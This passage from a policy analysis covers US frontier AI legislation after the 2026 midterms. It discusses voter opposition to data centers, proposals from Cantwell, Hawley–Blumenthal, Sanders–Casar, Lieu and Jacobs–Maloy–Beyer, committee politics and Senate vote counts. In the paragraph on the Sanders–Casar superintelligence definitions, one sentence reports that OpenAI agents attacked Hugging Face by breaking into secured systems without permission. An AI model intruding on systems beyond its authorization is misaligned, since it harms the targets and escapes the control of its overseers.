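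The effect of the spending is difficult to determine. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rejected "industry-backed candidates," but their examples are about candidates' positions on data centers, not donations from either network. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, as did a Michigan Democrat who had called for a pause in AI development, but two races prove little about the effect of the spending. Money can also influence members it does not target, since a member who has seen a rival face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may vote more cautiously to avoid the same.

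### Different worries, different laws

The best evidence on why people oppose data centers comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which its researchers described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

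Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks objections to data centers reflect a fear of losing jobs to AI. His group wants AI safeguards, so he has an interest in this interpretation, but the CBS finding gives it some support. People answering an open question tend to mention the first thing that comes to mind, and a complaint about noise may stem from a worry about jobs or runaway machines. Even so, a member of Congress who wants to respond to these voters has several easier options than regulating frontier models.

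An energy-permit bill from Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, which the Senate advanced in November, would direct federal energy regulators to protect households' power bills from the costs data centers add to the grid. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a fund to retrain workers. These proposals, like the competing chatbot bills aimed at parents, need neither a compute threshold nor an auditor.

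Many experts worry more about losing control of AI than about electricity bills, but voters don't see that risk in their daily lives. The election therefore helps frontier safety bills less than one would expect from the 56 percent figure. A party could keep most of its candidates' promises about AI by passing an energy bill and a child safety bill, without placing any new duties on frontier developers.

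Combining the subjects in one bill would increase voter support for the frontier rules, but it would also involve the committees that handle energy, labor and taxes. That problem led Obernolte and Trahan to split up their draft.

### Five proposals for 2027

Democrats and some Republicans have outlined several frontier safety laws for the new Congress, besides Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. The proposals differ most in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

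| Proposal | Fairness to smaller companies | Competition with China | Safety and public confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework | Separate standards for open-source models, but audits cost small developers relatively more | Delay depends on the length of the audit | Independent audit before release; disclosure of serious risks |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | No exemption by size; high minimum fine | No deadline for testing, but no pass mark either | Federal testing, partly classified |
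| Sanders–Casar ban | Halts new work, which may protect products already on sale | Pause of unknown length | Strictest protection against catastrophic risk |
| Lieu's kill-switch bill | Cheap for closed models, difficult for open-weight ones | Almost no delay | Shutdown power after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline | Duties aimed at frontier laboratories; states may add more | Delay depends on when the outside check takes place | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power |

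Maria Cantwell's framework could matter most in the Senate, because she is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and chaired it from 2021 to 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. The FRONTIER Act does not make developers wait for such an audit.

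Because the standards would depend on potential harm, a start-up with a small but dangerous model would also have to wait for an audit, unless Congress exempted it. Cantwell proposes specialized standards for open-source models, which is a sensible way to avoid banning them by accident.

Her plan goes well beyond frontier models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the plan also calls for human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, with a way for people to challenge decisions. These provisions respond to ordinary voters' worries, but they resemble the parts of Colorado's original law that drew the strongest business opposition, and they could apply to small companies that use AI but don't develop it. She also wants an emergency line to Beijing like the Cold War "red phone," which would build on the incident channel the two governments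 announced in September.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute." *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) calls a regulatory patchwork costly and self-defeating. Cantwell is unlikely to accept preemption without substantial concessions, since she led the amendment that removed the state-law moratorium in 2025.

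Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) contains no standard that a model must pass, although Nextgov described it as an approval framework. A developer must take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over what the department asks for, including the model's code, training data and parameters. If it does so, the bill does not forbid release, even after a bad test result. Reason's warning about nationalization also needs correcting, because the department would only draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization, and Congress would have to act on them.

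The bill is closer to compulsory research than to a license. The department would have to use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a good answer to the complaint that Congress would be regulating a technology it doesn't understand. The bill would do less for public confidence, because much of the testing would be classified.

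The bill sets a harsh minimum fine of $1 million a day, which a judge could not reduce for a small company. Its definition of a developer also includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that adapted a large open-weight model and ignored the program would owe at least a year's revenue in fines after 20 days. Limiting the duty to the company that trained the model would spare such firms, but it would also exempt anyone else who removed the model's safeguards.

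A bill from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had issued rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means that the government dissolves the company.

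Penalties like these require a clear definition of superintelligence, but the sponsors have described it in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers a system that can match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The announcement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers one that exceeds them across "most domains." Both also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. A model that is better than people at mathematics, programming, translation and medical diagnosis but cannot manage a shop might be illegal under the first description and legal under the second.

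Crowell & Moring lists further criteria in the bill, such as the ability to break into secured systems without permission. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had this ability. A developer would need to know whether one such ability is enough or a system must have all of them.

The pause is also the proposal most vulnerable to the argument about China. If the new department took a year to write its rules while Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month American lead would be gone before the pause ended. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. This answers the objection only if other governments agree or the controls work. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which is good evidence that people close to the technology are frightened,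 but their support doesn't make a pause easier to negotiate with China.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require much less of developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep an off switch at little expense and without delaying anything. But the government could order a shutdown only when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, so the bill would work best alongside testing that finds dangerous abilities earlier. Lieu's planned bill on testing and audits could provide for that.

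Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, published the outline of a fifth proposal on 19 November with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Their SAFE AI Act would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling." Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead model testing.

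Maloy's support is the most interesting part because she represents Utah, where the White House opposed Doug Fiefia's frontier bill, and she praised the outline for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Other Republicans could make this conservative argument for floor preemption without appearing to favor big government. Maloy also wants companies to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. If that means an outside check must finish before release, the bill will delay releases somewhat, and the sponsors, who are still writing the text, will have to decide how long a check may take.

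### Who would write the law

House Democrats could give one panel responsibility for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule this out, but the incoming committee leaders lobbying against it have a strong position because he needs their cooperation on everything else. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, supported a joint House-Senate committee. He then challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports the joint committee, according to Lau and colleagues.

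A new panel would help only if it could approve bills itself. Without that power, it could hold hearings and write reports, but a bill would still have to go through Energy and Commerce, Science, Judiciary and any other committee with jurisdiction. Jeffries could get some of the benefit without taking power from any committee by setting a deadline for each to finish its part. In November, House members from both parties started a less formal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer leads with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills, but it cannot send them to the floor.

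The committees will also be investigating. Democrats have promised inquiries into Nvidia, the administration's chip exports and the companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Hearings could help a safety bill by putting facts about those incidents on the public record, as parents' testimony helped the GUARD Act through committee. But they could also take staff and months that a complicated bill needs, and a Republican who has just spent a hearing defending the president may be unwilling to negotiate with the chair.

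### Counting the votes

If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes in the House. Democrats have at least 259 seats, so they can pass one without any Republicans even if 41 Democrats vote against it. The Senate is the first real obstacle. If all 56 Democrats vote together, cloture needs four Republicans, or one in every 11. If six Democrats object, cloture needs ten.

Josh Hawley already supports mandatory federal evaluation. John Curtis of Utah has sponsored a chatbot bill, Todd Young of Indiana helped write the 2024 roadmap, and Jim Banks of Indiana led the GAIN AI Act. Those four would be enough, but a senator who supports a research budget or a limit on chip sales may not vote for audits of American companies.

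Democrats may not stay united either. They split over the Great American AI Act in June. Sanders and Casar's supporters want to halt advanced development, which many other Democrats will not accept. Ro Khanna of California plans another bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. The leaders must either choose one plan and disappoint the other sponsors or combine the plans into a bill that frightens the four Republicans.

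Mondaq's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* describes a split among Republicans between members close to the technology industry, who want to preempt state laws, and defenders of states' rights, who do not. A floor could win over Republicans who think like Maloy, while a ceiling could win over those who think like Obernolte. A sponsor has to guess which group includes four senators who would vote for the bill, and most Democrats will accept only a floor.

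Overriding a veto is much harder. If every senator voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate. In the House, two-thirds of all 435 members is 290, so Democrats would need 28 to 31 Republicans, depending on how many of the three seats missing from the count of 259 to 173 go to Democrats.

Absences can make a veto override a little easier because it takes two-thirds of the senators voting, while cloture takes 60 votes when every seat is filled, even if some senators are absent. If ten Republicans stayed away and the other 90 senators voted, 60 votes would be enough to override, so four Republicans could supply the remaining votes. A senator who dislikes a veto but fears the president might prefer to be absent, though ten are unlikely to do so for the same vote.

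### What the White House might sign

Trump has shown no sign of wanting a strict law since the election. Days after the vote, he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. Voters had just opposed letting the same companies build them in the United States. Unless the companies can find willing communities, they may have to persuade the public that AI is worth the trouble. An independent audit with published results might help.

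Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward a light-touch law. That is probably right for any bill that could be signed, but it leaves open which light-touch law would satisfy both the president and 60 senators. In its March framework, the administration asked Congress to create no new AI rulemaking body and to stop states from regulating AI development. Sanders and Casar's proposed department would conflict with the first request, and the floor in the Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline would conflict with the second. Cantwell's framework and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill rely on existing agencies, so they meet at least the first request.

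Trump might still sign a modest bill. He signed the Take It Down Act, and his own accord with the companies provides for internal controls and outside assessment. He would struggle to call a bill radical for making those promises binding. The preemption clause would be harder to agree on, because Democrats have little reason to give up state laws in exchange for duties the companies say they have already accepted.

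The election has also made preemption harder to achieve. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so more states can now pass frontier AI laws like those of California and Illinois. Each new law would strengthen both the companies' demand for a single federal rule and the opposition to it.
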